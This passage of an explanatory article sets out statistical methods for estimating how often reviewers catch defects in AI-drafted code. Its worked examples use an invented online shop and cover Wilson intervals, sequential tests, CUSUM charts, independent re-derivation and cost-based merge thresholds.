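Whether drafts are worse in one domain than in another is mostly a guess, because none of the studies described here compares confirmed draft defect rates for access control, concurrency, database migrations, infrastructure configuration and performance work. CodeRabbit's ratios are a reason to look at concurrency and performance, but not to set a stricter rule for them. A team that uses a current model may find that its worst drafts involve a routine part of its own business rules that no benchmark covers.

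The harm an escaped defect would do is easier to judge in advance. The people who run the system usually know which mistakes they could reverse in ten minutes and which would mean calling customers. It makes sense to measure the catch rate first in the domains where an escape would do the most harm, because a wrong guess about the rate is most harmful there.

Measuring all four domains at once would take far more planted defects than the 20 in the invented team's first trial. An even split would put only five in each domain. If reviewers caught four of five in one domain and two of five in another, they might still be equally good at both.

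## Estimating a domain's catch rate from few trials

A second invented team runs an online shop. Over a year it planted 112 defects in AI-drafted changes, and its reviewers caught 77 of them, or 69%.

| Invented shop | Planted | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web interface | 40 | 32 | 80% | 65–90% |
| Service endpoints | 40 | 28 | 70% | 55–82% |
| Database migrations | 20 | 11 | 55% | 34–74% |
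| Access control | 12 | 6 | 50% | 25–75% |

A service endpoint is an address where other programs can ask the shop for data or tell it to do something, such as cancel an order. The last column shows the interval of true catch rates that fit each result reasonably well. If the shop repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

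The reviewers may be missing anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of the access control defects. Mistakes in access control and migrations hurt this shop the most, yet those two domains had only 32 of the 112 trials. This can easily happen when a team plants defects where its developers are busiest.

### Calculating the interval

The formula in most textbooks for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. If reviewers caught 12 defects out of 12, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if 12 trials were enough to show that reviewers would never miss a defect.

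The formula is also unreliable in less extreme cases. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often its 95% interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 50%, the interval contains it 95.1% of the time with 17 trials but only 90.4% with 18. When the true rate is 0.5%, the figures are 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. These jumps occur because the number of successes has to be a whole number, so a larger sample doesn't guarantee a better interval.

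A better formula goes back to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. For X catches in n trials, with p = X/n and z = 1.96, the interval is

(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√n / (n + z²) × √(p(1 − p) + z²/(4n))

For the web interface, X is 32 and n is 40. The first part is 33.92 / 43.84, or 77.4%. The second part is 0.283 × √(0.16 + 0.024), or 12.1 percentage points. The interval runs from 65% to 90%, extending further below the observed 80% than above it.

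Wilson's interval includes every possible true catch rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. Wilson's method calculates the standard error from each possible rate, whereas the textbook formula uses the observed rate and so gives a standard error of zero when that rate is 100%. For 12 catches out of 12, Wilson's interval is 76% to 100%.

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one called the Jeffreys interval, which for access control is 24% to 76%, almost the same as Wilson's. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small AI benchmarks with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson's interval stayed reliable at much smaller sizes. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and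 Trust the Results*, also favours Wilson's interval for pass/fail results from 15 to 100 trials, and warns that bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, tend to be too narrow.

Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 trials, so it would report none for the shop's 12 access control trials. The cut-off is partly a matter of judgement, and Wilson's formula still works with 12. But the interval it gives, 25% to 75%, is so wide that it is mostly a reason to run more trials.

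### Whether the domains really differ

Bowyer and colleagues recommend comparing two rates by drawing many plausible values for each and counting how often one is higher. This method gives a probability of about 98% that the shop's reviewers have a higher catch rate on the web interface than on access control.

That overstates the evidence, because this pair has the widest gap of the six pairs that four domains make. If all four domains had the same true catch rate, differences as large as those in the table would still occur about 11% of the time. The shop has good reason to suspect that its reviewers are weaker on access control, but the trials alone don't establish it. They provide almost no evidence on whether the catch rate is lower for access control than for migrations.

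### How many trials are enough

When reviewers catch about half the defects, 12 trials give an interval of plus or minus 25 percentage points. It takes 48 trials to get within 14 points, 93 to get within 10, and 381 to get within 5. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many trials, so few teams will measure a domain's catch rate to within 5 points.

The shop could still have divided its 112 trials better. With 28 in each domain, the access control interval would have narrowed from ±25 points to about ±17, while the web interface interval would have widened only from ±12 to about ±14.

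#### When reviewers miss nothing

A perfect score is less reassuring than it looks. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of n catches in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n trials produce no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. After 12 straight catches, the miss rate could still be about 3/12, or 25% (the exact bound is 22%). To claim a catch rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a team needs 59 straight catches, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. At the same confidence, the team needs 29 to claim at least 90% and 299 to claim at least 99%.

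Even excellent reviewers may fail this test. Those who catch 97% of defects have only a 17% chance of catching 59 in a row, and those who catch 99% have a 55% chance. A team can allow for one miss by planning 93 trials from the start. Restarting the count after every miss would invalidate the test, because even mediocre reviewers would eventually catch 59 in a row.

#### Stopping early

A team that only needs to choose between two actions can often stop sooner. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) describes a plan in which the tester chooses the risk of each wrong decision in advance, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide.

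Suppose the shop will leave access control reviews as they are if the catch rate is 80%, will add a second reviewer if it is 50%, and accepts a 5% risk of each mistake. Each catch adds ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, to a running total, and each miss adds ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The shop stops testing when the total reaches 2.94 or −2.94, where 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05). After its six catches and six misses, the total is −2.68. If the total hadn't already crossed a limit, one more miss would take it past −2.94, and the shop would add a second reviewer.

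This plan needs about 12 to 14 trials on average if the true rate is one of the two candidates, compared with about 25 for a fixed-size test with the same risks. It takes longer if the true rate is between them. The plan only determines which action to take, and a catch rate calculated from a test that stopped early can be misleading.

### Borrowing from the other domains

The shop's 100 trials in its other three domains are probably some guide to how its reviewers handle access control. Partial pooling uses those trials by moving each domain's estimate towards the overall rate, with the estimates for domains with few trials moving furthest.

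The usual method is a beta-binomial model. It assumes that the domains' true catch rates vary around a common average and describes that variation with a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0% to 100%. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, which work like a catches and b misses that the team had already seen. After X catches in n trials, the estimated catch rate is

(a + X) / (a + b + n)

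The shop centres its prior, the distribution it starts from, on the overall 69% and gives it the same weight as 20 trials. That sets a at 13.75 and b at 6.25. For access control, the estimate is (13.75 + 6) / (20 + 12), or 62%.

| Invented shop | Own trials only | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Web interface | 80% | 76% |
| Service endpoints | 70% | 70% |
| Database migrations | 55% | 62% |
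| Access control | 50% | 62% |

The estimate depends heavily on the prior's weight. A prior equivalent to five trials would give an access control estimate of 56%, and one equivalent to 100 would give 67%. The spread between the shop's four domains suggests a weight of about 24, but four domains are far too few to settle it. Bowyer and colleagues use priors that favour no particular rate in their analyses, and caution that an informative prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias.

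Partial pooling, which borrows data from other domains, is justified when the same people review all the domains, the planted defects are of similar kinds, and the team has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect one domain to be harder than the others. It keeps a few lucky early catches from inflating the estimate. If the shop opened a new domain for its search page and reviewers caught the first three defects, the pooled estimate would be 73%, which is much more plausible than 100%.

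Access control fails this test, because its typical fault is a missing check, which most reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues overlooked. The web interface and the endpoints also supplied 80 of the 112 trials behind the overall 69%. If the shop centred its prior on the unweighted average of the four domain rates, 64%, the estimate for access control would be 59%.

Partial pooling can make a domain look safer than it is, and this affects the interval more than the estimate. Pooling changes the access control interval from 25–75% to about 45–78%, which raises the lowest plausible catch rate by 20 points without any new access control trials. If the true rate is 40%, 60 of every 100 defective access control changes would escape, while the pooled estimate would lead the shop to expect 38.

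A team can reasonably use pooled estimates to decide where to plant defects next. Before it relaxes the checks on a dangerous domain, it should look at that domain's own trials, even if they give a very wide interval for the catch rate.

### Trials that repeat each other

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the shop's 12 access control trials used only four planted defects, each shown to three reviewers, who all caught the same two and missed the other two. The score is still 6 of 12, but the shop has learned about only four defects. An interval for 2 of 4 runs from 15% to 85%.

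Reviewers will usually agree less closely than that. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that the results are worth is

effective trials = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of reviews of each defect and ρ measures how alike those reviews are. It is 0 if two reviews of the same defect agree no more often than reviews of different defects, and 1 if they always agree. With k = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the 12 trials are worth six, and the interval runs from 19% to 81%.

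The same formula applies when one person reviews many defects. If eight reviewers each handled five of the 40 web interface trials, and ρ between one person's results was 0.1, the 40 trials would be worth about 29 independent ones. How much this matters depends on whose catch rate the shop wants to know. If the same two people review every access control change, repeated trials with those two are a fair test of that arrangement, so long as the defects differ, but they don't measure how well a colleague who fills in during the holidays would do.

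Bowyer and colleagues tested several ways of handling repetition on simulated benchmarks that ask multiple questions about each passage of text. With little data, the textbook interval was too narrow even after a standard correction for grouped questions. A Bayesian model that gave each passage its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, produced intervals of the right width. A team could use the same model with planted defects in place of passages, but it would be better to avoid repetition by planting a new defect for each trial and rotating the reviewers.

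### When the model changes

The shop's figures are from a past year. If the shop switches to a new version of its coding agent, the draft defect rate, d, changes immediately, and the shop should measure it again. The catch rate may change too, but the human reviewers are the same people, so their old trials keep some value.

One way to discount old trials is to multiply both the catches and the trials by a weight between 0 and 1. At half weight, the web interface's 32 catches in 40 trials count as 16 in 20. Suppose the shop then plants ten defects taken from the new agent's wrong patches, and reviewers catch five.

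| Weight on the old web interface trials | Combined result | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 37 of 50 | 74% |
| Half | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| None | 5 of 10 | 50% |

The right weight for the old trials depends on how similar the new defects are to the old ones, so no formula can supply it. But the new results can show that a weight is too high. If the catch rate were still 80%, reviewers would catch five or fewer out of ten defects only about 3% of the time, so the shop has good reason to give the old trials little or no weight until it has run more new ones.

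When the AI reviewer's own model changes, its old trials should normally get no weight because they come from what is effectively a different reviewer. Rerunning it on the old planted defects takes little effort.

### Noticing a fall in the catch rate

Planting a few defects regularly can reveal a decline in the catch rate between larger trials, but not if the team only adds the results to a running average. Hospitals have the same problem with surgical results. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, point out that adding up results over a period can delay noticing that a surgeon's performance has changed. They recommend a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which updates after every case.

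The chart keeps a score that rises with each failure and falls with each success, but never goes below zero. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the rule as

C = max(0, previous C + W)

For planted defects, W is ln(m₁/m₀) after a miss and ln((1 − m₁)/(1 − m₀)) after a catch, where m₀ is the usual miss rate and m₁ is a miss rate the team would find unacceptable. Wald's plan uses the same kind of weights. The floor at zero stops a long run of good results from building up a negative total that would hide a later decline.

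For the web interface, the shop sets m₀ at 20% and m₁ at 50%. A miss then adds 0.92 to the score and a catch subtracts 0.47. The ratio is close to two to one, so the shop can add 2 for a miss and subtract 1 for a catch. It will investigate when the score reaches 8. The first ten results below are from the trials that followed the change of agent.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
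|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | catch | miss | catch | catch | miss | miss | catch | miss | catch | miss | catch | miss | miss |
| Score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The chart signals at the thirteenth trial, when reviewers have caught six of the 13. A running average over all 53 web interface trials would still be 72%, inside the original interval of 65–90%.

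Where to put the limit is a compromise between false alarms and delay, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains for surgery. With these scores, the averages are:

| Limit | Trials until a false alarm, catch rate still 80% | Trials until a signal, catch rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91 | 10 |
| 8 | 254 | 14 |

Smaller declines take longer to detect. If the catch rate fell only to 65%, the chart with a limit of 8 would take about 33 trials on average to signal the drop, or most of a year at one planted defect a week.

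For access control, with 12 trials a year, a separate chart would be nearly useless. Hospitals use a version that adjusts for each patient's risk, so a healthy patient's death raises the score more than a very sick patient's. The shop could use this version to put all four domains on one chart. If the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds of a miss, a missed web interface defect adds 0.51 to the score, while a missed access control defect adds only 0.29 because misses are more common there. The combined chart would detect a decline across all domains much sooner, for instance when reviewers are overworked. A decline in access control alone could still go unnoticed among the results from busier domains.

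A signal also doesn't prove that the reviewers have got worse, because the shop began planting the new agent's mistakes when it changed agents, and these may be harder to find. If it had kept planting a few defects of the old kind, it could check whether reviewers still catch those at the old rate. Either way, more of the new agent's defects are probably getting through review, but more careful reviewing will help only if the reviewers have got worse.

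Some events are good enough reasons for new trials without waiting for a chart:

- The coding agent gets a new model, or the team starts giving it a different kind of work.
- The AI reviewer gets a new model, new instructions or a different effort setting.
- Experienced reviewers leave, or the number of changes per reviewer rises sharply.
- People start seeing the AI reviewer's comments before they write their own.
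- A serious defect escapes that is unlike anything the team has planted.
- An audit sample gives a catch rate well below the one from planted defects.

The new trials should go first to the domains that the event affects. If an experienced engineer leaves after reviewing most of the shop's access control changes, the 6 of 12 catch rate mostly reflects that person's work, and the shop has almost no evidence about their replacement.

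## Deciding which changes need full human re-derivation

In the invented shop's trials, reviewers caught half of the planted access control defects and 55% of those in database migrations. The shop could also have an engineer re-derive changes of both kinds from the specification. But re-deriving an access control change takes about 12 hours, so the shop should do this only where the defects the engineer would find would cost more than the engineer's time.

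### How re-derivation works

Suppose a coding agent has drafted a new rule for the shop: support staff may cancel a customer's order within 30 minutes, but only in their own sales region. Reviewers have approved the draft. Before merging it, the shop takes these steps:

1. Pick an engineer who knows the domain but did not write the coding agent's instructions or review the draft.
2. Give the engineer the specification, the code as it stood before the change and the existing tests, but not the draft, its description, its new tests or the reviewers' comments.
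3. Have the engineer write a solution without asking a coding agent for the logic.
4. Run both solutions on the same inputs and compare the results.
5. Find the cause of every difference, correct whatever is wrong and compare again.

The engineer will have questions, such as whether the 30 minutes start when the customer orders or when the payment clears. Whoever owns the specification should answer them in writing, without looking at the draft. A question like this is useful in itself because the draft must already depend on one answer, perhaps without anyone having noticed.

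For the cancellation rule, the shop can compare the solutions on every combination of role, region and a few order ages, including 29, 30 and 31 minutes. For a migration, it can run both versions on copies of the same database and compare the resulting tables. Some differences, such as rounding in the last decimal place, will be harmless, so the shop should decide in advance which to ignore.

The shop should also check invariants, conditions that any correct solution must meet. For example, a migration that reorganises customer records must not change the number of customers or the total they owe. This check can reveal a mistake that both solutions share and that comparing them may miss. Someone should then read the two solutions side by side to check behaviour the test inputs did not cover, such as whether the code records who cancelled an order.

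When the engineer's solution and the AI's draft disagree, either or both may be wrong, or the specification may allow both readings. If the specification is unclear, its owner should decide what it means and rewrite it before anyone corrects the code.

The engineer needs to redo only the part of the change that could do serious harm. In this case, that means redoing the rule for who may cancel an order but not the page that displays the cancel button.

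The reviewers gave their verdict before the comparison, so each defect that re-derivation finds in an approved draft is one they missed. The shop can use these missed defects to check the catch rate it measured with planted defects.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, which engineers have used since the 1970s, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. If two versions each failed on one input in 1,000, and their failures were independent, both would fail on only one input in a million.

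Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

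Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie in a straight line. The angle at one of the points must then be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another. The first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs, so the two versions differed on the other 194. In a similar case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

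These examples are encouraging for re-derivation. A voting system works only if most of its versions are right on every input, but re-derivation can reveal a mistake if the two solutions differ on just one test input. It can therefore expose some mistakes that both authors made.

Some safety systems also act on any disagreement. According to Knight and Leveson, the Airbus A310's slat and flap control ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much, and a railway system in Gothenburg turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. Bishop (1995) calculates in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that if three-quarters of versions are fault-free, 94% of pairs contain at least one fault-free version, while 84% of groups of three contain a fault-free majority.

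The experiment drew criticism, partly because its programmers were students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some critics of misdescribing their work. Bishop notes that the missile program often needs only one of several conditions to be true, so an error in one has no effect when another is true. Faults then tend to become visible on the same inputs, even when they are unrelated. The tenfold excess may therefore be unusually high, but shared failures also limited the benefit of using several versions in later experiments where this effect was small. In one by NASA, the average group of three versions still failed a quarter as often as a single version.

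#### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile specification to coding agents in 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

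Most of these failures came from one mistake. The program had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many versions calculated the circle through all three, which is larger when the triangle is obtuse. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks like a simple geometry error.

Their results give a rough idea of how often a second version exposes a defect. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 121 of the 210 possible pairs. If the draft were one of those 21 and the second version were any of the other 47 programs, the two would fail on different sets of inputs about 75% of the time, so comparing them could expose the fault.

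That figure depends on having a million inputs to compare. A fault that affects 400 inputs in a million has only a one-in-three chance of appearing among 1,000 random ones, so the shop should deliberately include boundary cases such as 30 minutes. A person and a coding agent may also share fewer mistakes than two coding agents do, but neither experiment compared human versions with AI ones.

### Double programming in clinical trials

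Statisticians who analyse clinical trials often use a form of re-derivation called double programming. One programmer produces the analysis, another writes a separate program from the same plan, and they compare the numbers. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed academic trials units in the UK, and 24 of the 31 that replied used the method. Most of the 24 applied it to the trial's main outcome, and only three said a formal risk assessment covered its use.

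Drug regulators don't require full human re-derivation for everything. The UK medicines regulator also accepts other methods, such as reviewing the code while checking its output against the raw data. According to Gupta and Sabat Stofsel (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to validate their trial datasets and results but doesn't say how.

Gamble and colleagues propose choosing the method for each program based on the impact of an error, its likelihood and the chance that someone would notice it. These correspond closely to the loss from an escape, the draft defect rate and the catch rate, although Gamble and colleagues don't combine them in a formula.

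Double programming is widely used, but Zheng found no research on its reliability and built a mathematical model of it in *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation for Analysis Results*. The model divides a program into small steps. If two programmers each get 2% of the steps wrong, their results disagree on about 4% of steps, and both are wrong on about 0.04%. Zheng assumes that both programmers make the same mistake on that 0.04%, so comparing their results would not reveal it.

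On those figures, the comparison would expose 98% of the first programmer's errors. However, both the model and the simulation Zheng used to check it assume that the programmers make errors independently. Knight and Leveson's results suggest the real share is lower. Zheng also says most undetected errors in practice involve the algorithm or the rules for handling data, which come from the trial's documents. The second programmer therefore has to read those documents independently instead of asking the first programmer what they mean.

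### When the specification is wrong

Re-derivation misses defects when both authors make the same coding mistake, and it misses more when the specification is wrong, because both authors follow it. In most of the early experiments that Bishop reviews, the specification was the main cause of shared faults. One experiment with three versions of a nuclear reactor's shutdown system found 104 faults, of which 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the coding faults, but 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification.

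In another project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program. They compared the programs and found seven faults, all caused by gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Because the teams had read the requirements differently, five of the faults appeared in only one version, where a comparison would reveal them. The other two each appeared in two of the three versions. Knight and Leveson found no specification errors behind their shared faults, but they had already used an earlier experiment to help correct their specification.

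Re-derivation therefore has a fair chance of exposing an ambiguous specification, because two readers may interpret it differently, but almost no chance of exposing one that is clear but wrong. If the shop's specification omitted sales regions, the engineer and the coding agent would both let support staff cancel orders in any region, and the two solutions would agree on every input. Someone who knows what the business needs has to check the specification itself, preferably before anyone writes code from it.

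Ordinary review and testing remain necessary too. A University of California thesis, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, applied voting, testing, code reading, built-in checks and automated analysis to separately written versions of one program. Most of the faults it examined were each caught by only one of these techniques.

### The break-even catch rate

As before, d(1 − c) is the escape rate after ordinary review. Let g be the share of review-missed defects that re-derivation finds, L the average loss from an escape and k the cost of re-deriving one change, including the time spent settling differences. Re-derivation is worthwhile when

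d(1 − c)gL > k

Solving for c gives the merge threshold, the catch rate below which re-derivation is worth its cost:

c* = 1 − k / (dgL)

The shop assumes g is 0.7, slightly below the 75% from the coding agents' missile programs, because some of the defects that reviewers miss will be in the specification. For a migration, d is 10%, L is $60,000 and k is $1,500, so c* is 1 − 1,500 / 4,200, or 64%.

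| Invented shop | d | L | k | Threshold c* | Measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 8% | $150,000 | $1,800 | 79% | 50% (25–75%) |
| Database migrations | 10% | $60,000 | $1,500 | 64% | 55% (34–74%) |
| Service endpoints | 8% | $10,000 | $900 | none | 70% (55–82%) |
| Web interface | 6% | $2,000 | $600 | none | 80% (65–90%) |

For service endpoints and the web interface, the formula gives a threshold below zero, so re-derivation costs more than it saves on average, whatever the reviewers' catch rate. Even if reviewers caught nothing, re-deriving an endpoint change would cost $900 and prevent an average loss of $560.

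The shop ran 12 trials on access control changes, which left a very wide interval for the catch rate, but all of it lies below the 79% threshold. Re-deriving one of these changes prevents an average loss of $4,200 if the measured catch rate is correct, and $2,100 if the true rate is at the top of the interval. Both amounts exceed the $1,800 cost of re-derivation, so the shop can start re-deriving access control changes without measuring the catch rate more precisely.

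The decision is less clear for migrations because their interval includes the threshold. Re-derivation prevents an average loss of $1,890 per migration if the catch rate is 55%, but only $1,092 if it is 74%. The shop should re-derive migrations for now, since $1,890 is more than $1,500, but it has good reason to run more trials.

If every catch rate was equally plausible before the first 20 migration trials, there is now about an 18% chance that the true rate is above 64% and the shop is wasting money. Another 20 trials would sometimes reveal this, saving about $10 per migration on average. At 200 migrations a year, the shop would save $2,000 annually, so the trials would pay for themselves within two years if each trial cost less than $200. Another 20 access control trials would be very unlikely to change what the shop does.

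#### Checking the assumption about g

The shop can test g with the planted defects that reviewers missed. For each one, an engineer who has not seen the draft does the same task independently, and the shop counts how often comparing the two versions exposes the defect. Reviewers missed six defects in access control. If re-derivation exposed four of them, the 95% interval for g would run from 30% to 90%.

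That would be just enough for access control, where re-derivation is worthwhile if g is above 30%. For migrations, g has to be above 56%. These tests would also make g look too high unless some of the planted defects were in the specification.

### Weak points of the rule

#### Nobody knows the loss exactly

Of all the numbers in the formula, L is usually the least certain. A team may know what a day without sales costs but not how many customers would leave after a data leak. Instead of arguing over the exact figure, the team can calculate how large the loss would have to be for re-derivation to pay:

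L = k / (d(1 − c)g)

| Invented shop | Estimated loss per escape | Loss at which re-derivation pays |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | $150,000 | $64,000 |
| Database migrations | $60,000 | $48,000 |
| Service endpoints | $10,000 | $54,000 |
| Web interface | $2,000 | $71,000 |

The shop would still re-derive access control changes if the true loss were half its estimate, and it would still not re-derive endpoint changes if the true loss were five times its estimate. Migrations are again the difficult case, because a true loss just over 20% below the estimate would change the decision.

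The shop can also check its estimates against its accounts. At these estimates, 200 migrations a year would produce about nine escapes (200 × 10% × 45%), which would cost $540,000 at $60,000 each. If refunds, lost sales and repair work total far less than that, at least one of the estimates is probably too high.

#### Rare disasters dominate the average

The $150,000 for access control might be the average of 99 escapes that cost $50,000 each and one that costs $10 million. That disaster would account for two-thirds of the average. The shop makes about 100 access control changes a year, which lead to about four escapes, so it would see such a disaster about once in 25 years. It is unlikely to be able to tell from its own records whether the true frequency is one escape in 100 or one in 1,000.

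The difference matters because at one in 1,000 the average loss would be about $60,000, just below the $64,000 at which re-derivation pays. More testing would not settle it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical methods cannot measure the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also argue that experiments cannot show that separately written versions fail independently at such low rates.

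The expected loss is also the wrong measure if the company would not survive the disaster. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $10 million should be willing to pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

#### Some mistakes cannot be undone

A fixed rule may be better for such cases: a human always re-derives a change if a mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm, such as the loss of the only copy of customers' records. People then don't have to argue about L every time, and nobody can avoid the check by entering a lower estimate.

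Fixed rules can also misdirect effort. Gamble and colleagues discuss trials units that always double-program the main outcome and the safety results. They accept this as defensible, because those results are the most likely to change how doctors treat patients, but point out that a bigger risk may lie elsewhere, such as in a complicated calculation that feeds into the analysis. The shop should therefore keep its list of irreversible changes short and use the formula for everything else.

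#### Making mistakes cheaper

The shop could also limit the loss from defects it misses by releasing a change to 5% of its customers first, or by preparing a way to reverse the change quickly. Suppose it spends $100 per migration on a backup that it has tested by restoring it, and this cuts the average loss from $60,000 to $40,000. The expected saving is 10% × 45% × $20,000, or $900 per migration. After costs, the backup saves $800 per migration, while re-derivation saves $390.

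The backup reduces the damage that re-derivation can prevent, so the threshold for migrations falls from 64% to 46%. That is below the measured catch rate of 55%, so the shop should go back to ordinary review. It should still run the extra trials, because the new threshold, like the old one, is inside the interval around the measured rate.

Backups and staged releases are less useful for access control changes. The shop can withdraw a faulty permission rule within minutes, but it cannot take back customer data that someone has already copied. If a staged release cut the average loss only from $150,000 to $120,000, the threshold would still be 73%, so re-derivation would probably be worth the cost.

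#### Engineers have limited hours

Re-deriving 100 access control changes and 200 migrations would take 3,200 hours a year, which may be more than the shop has. Knight and Leveson's students reported spending an average of about 48 hours each on programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, so larger changes could take much longer than the shop estimates.

When hours are short, the shop should rank the work by the loss that each hour prevents:

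| Invented shop | Hours per change | Loss prevented per change | Loss prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 12 | $4,200 | $350 |
| Database migrations | 10 | $1,890 | $189 |
| Service endpoints | 6 | $168 | $28 |
| Web interface | 4 | $17 | $4 |

If the engineers could spare 2,000 hours, they would re-derive all the access control changes and 80 of the migrations, starting with those hardest to reverse. Knight and Leveson expected projects to make a similar choice, because few could afford to write a whole system twice.

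Ordinary reviewers may also relax once they know someone will re-derive the change. If this cut the catch rate for access control from 50% to 30%, the escape rate after both checks would rise from 1.2% to about 1.7%. That is still well below the 4% without re-derivation, but the shop should keep planting defects to find out whether reviewers are catching fewer of them.

#### A second AI draft might be enough

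Writing N separate versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. A team could ask another coding agent for a second solution and call in a person only when the two disagree.

Two AI solutions often share mistakes, though. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems. Taking the majority answer of three solutions achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 27% when all three came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, which reviewers are also likely to miss. Rewording the prompt made hardly any difference.

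Even when solutions failed on different tests, they often had the same underlying fault. For one problem about connected squares on a grid, 34 faulty solutions showed 16 patterns of failure, but most of the solutions relied on totals such as the size of the grid instead of on how the squares were arranged.

These figures describe majority voting, not a comparison in which a person investigates every difference, so they can't be used directly as estimates of g. The study also left out the largest models, partly because of cost. Newer coding agents may share fewer mistakes, but the missile program experiment used stronger agents and still found plenty of overlap in their mistakes.

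A second AI draft can be worthwhile even if it finds far fewer defects than a person would. Suppose it exposes 30% of the defects that reviewers miss in service endpoints and costs $50 per change, including the time people spend on disagreements. It would prevent an average loss of $72 per change, so it could save money on service endpoints, where human re-derivation never does. The second draft should come from a different company's model. It should not replace the engineer for access control, because it would catch fewer of the missed defects and those defects are expensive.

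### The shop's written policy

The rule needs to be short enough for people to apply without doing the calculation each time.

| Change | What happens after ordinary review | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | An engineer re-derives the permission logic | Trials put the catch rate above 79% |
| Migration that nobody could reverse | An engineer always re-derives it | Only if the shop finds a way to reverse it |
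| Other migrations | An engineer re-derives it until tested backups are in place; after that, no further check | After 20 more trials, using a threshold of 64% without backups and 46% with them |
| Service endpoints | No re-derivation | The estimated loss per escape passes $54,000 |
| Web interface | No re-derivation | The estimated loss per escape passes $71,000 |

If a change belongs in more than one row, the strictest row applies. The shop should recalculate the thresholds when it changes its coding agent, because a better agent would lower d, and re-derivation might then find too few defects to justify the work. If d for access control fell from 8% to 3%, for example, the threshold would drop from 79% to 43%, and the shop would re-derive those changes only if new trials showed that reviewers were catching fewer than 43% of the defects.

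## Merge policies in use

Meta has merged more than 331,000 code changes through a system that can approve them without a person. Amazon reportedly requires a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Neither company appears to have based its rule on a measured catch rate. Most other published merge policies also lack a measured catch rate, although some companies checked an AI reviewer's decisions in other ways before letting it approve changes.

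### Automatic approval at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), where "diff" is Meta's name for a pull request. Meta built RADAR because code was arriving faster than people could review it. Over a year, diffs per developer rose by 51%, mostly because of AI agents, and the amount of code in each human-submitted diff roughly doubled. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell.

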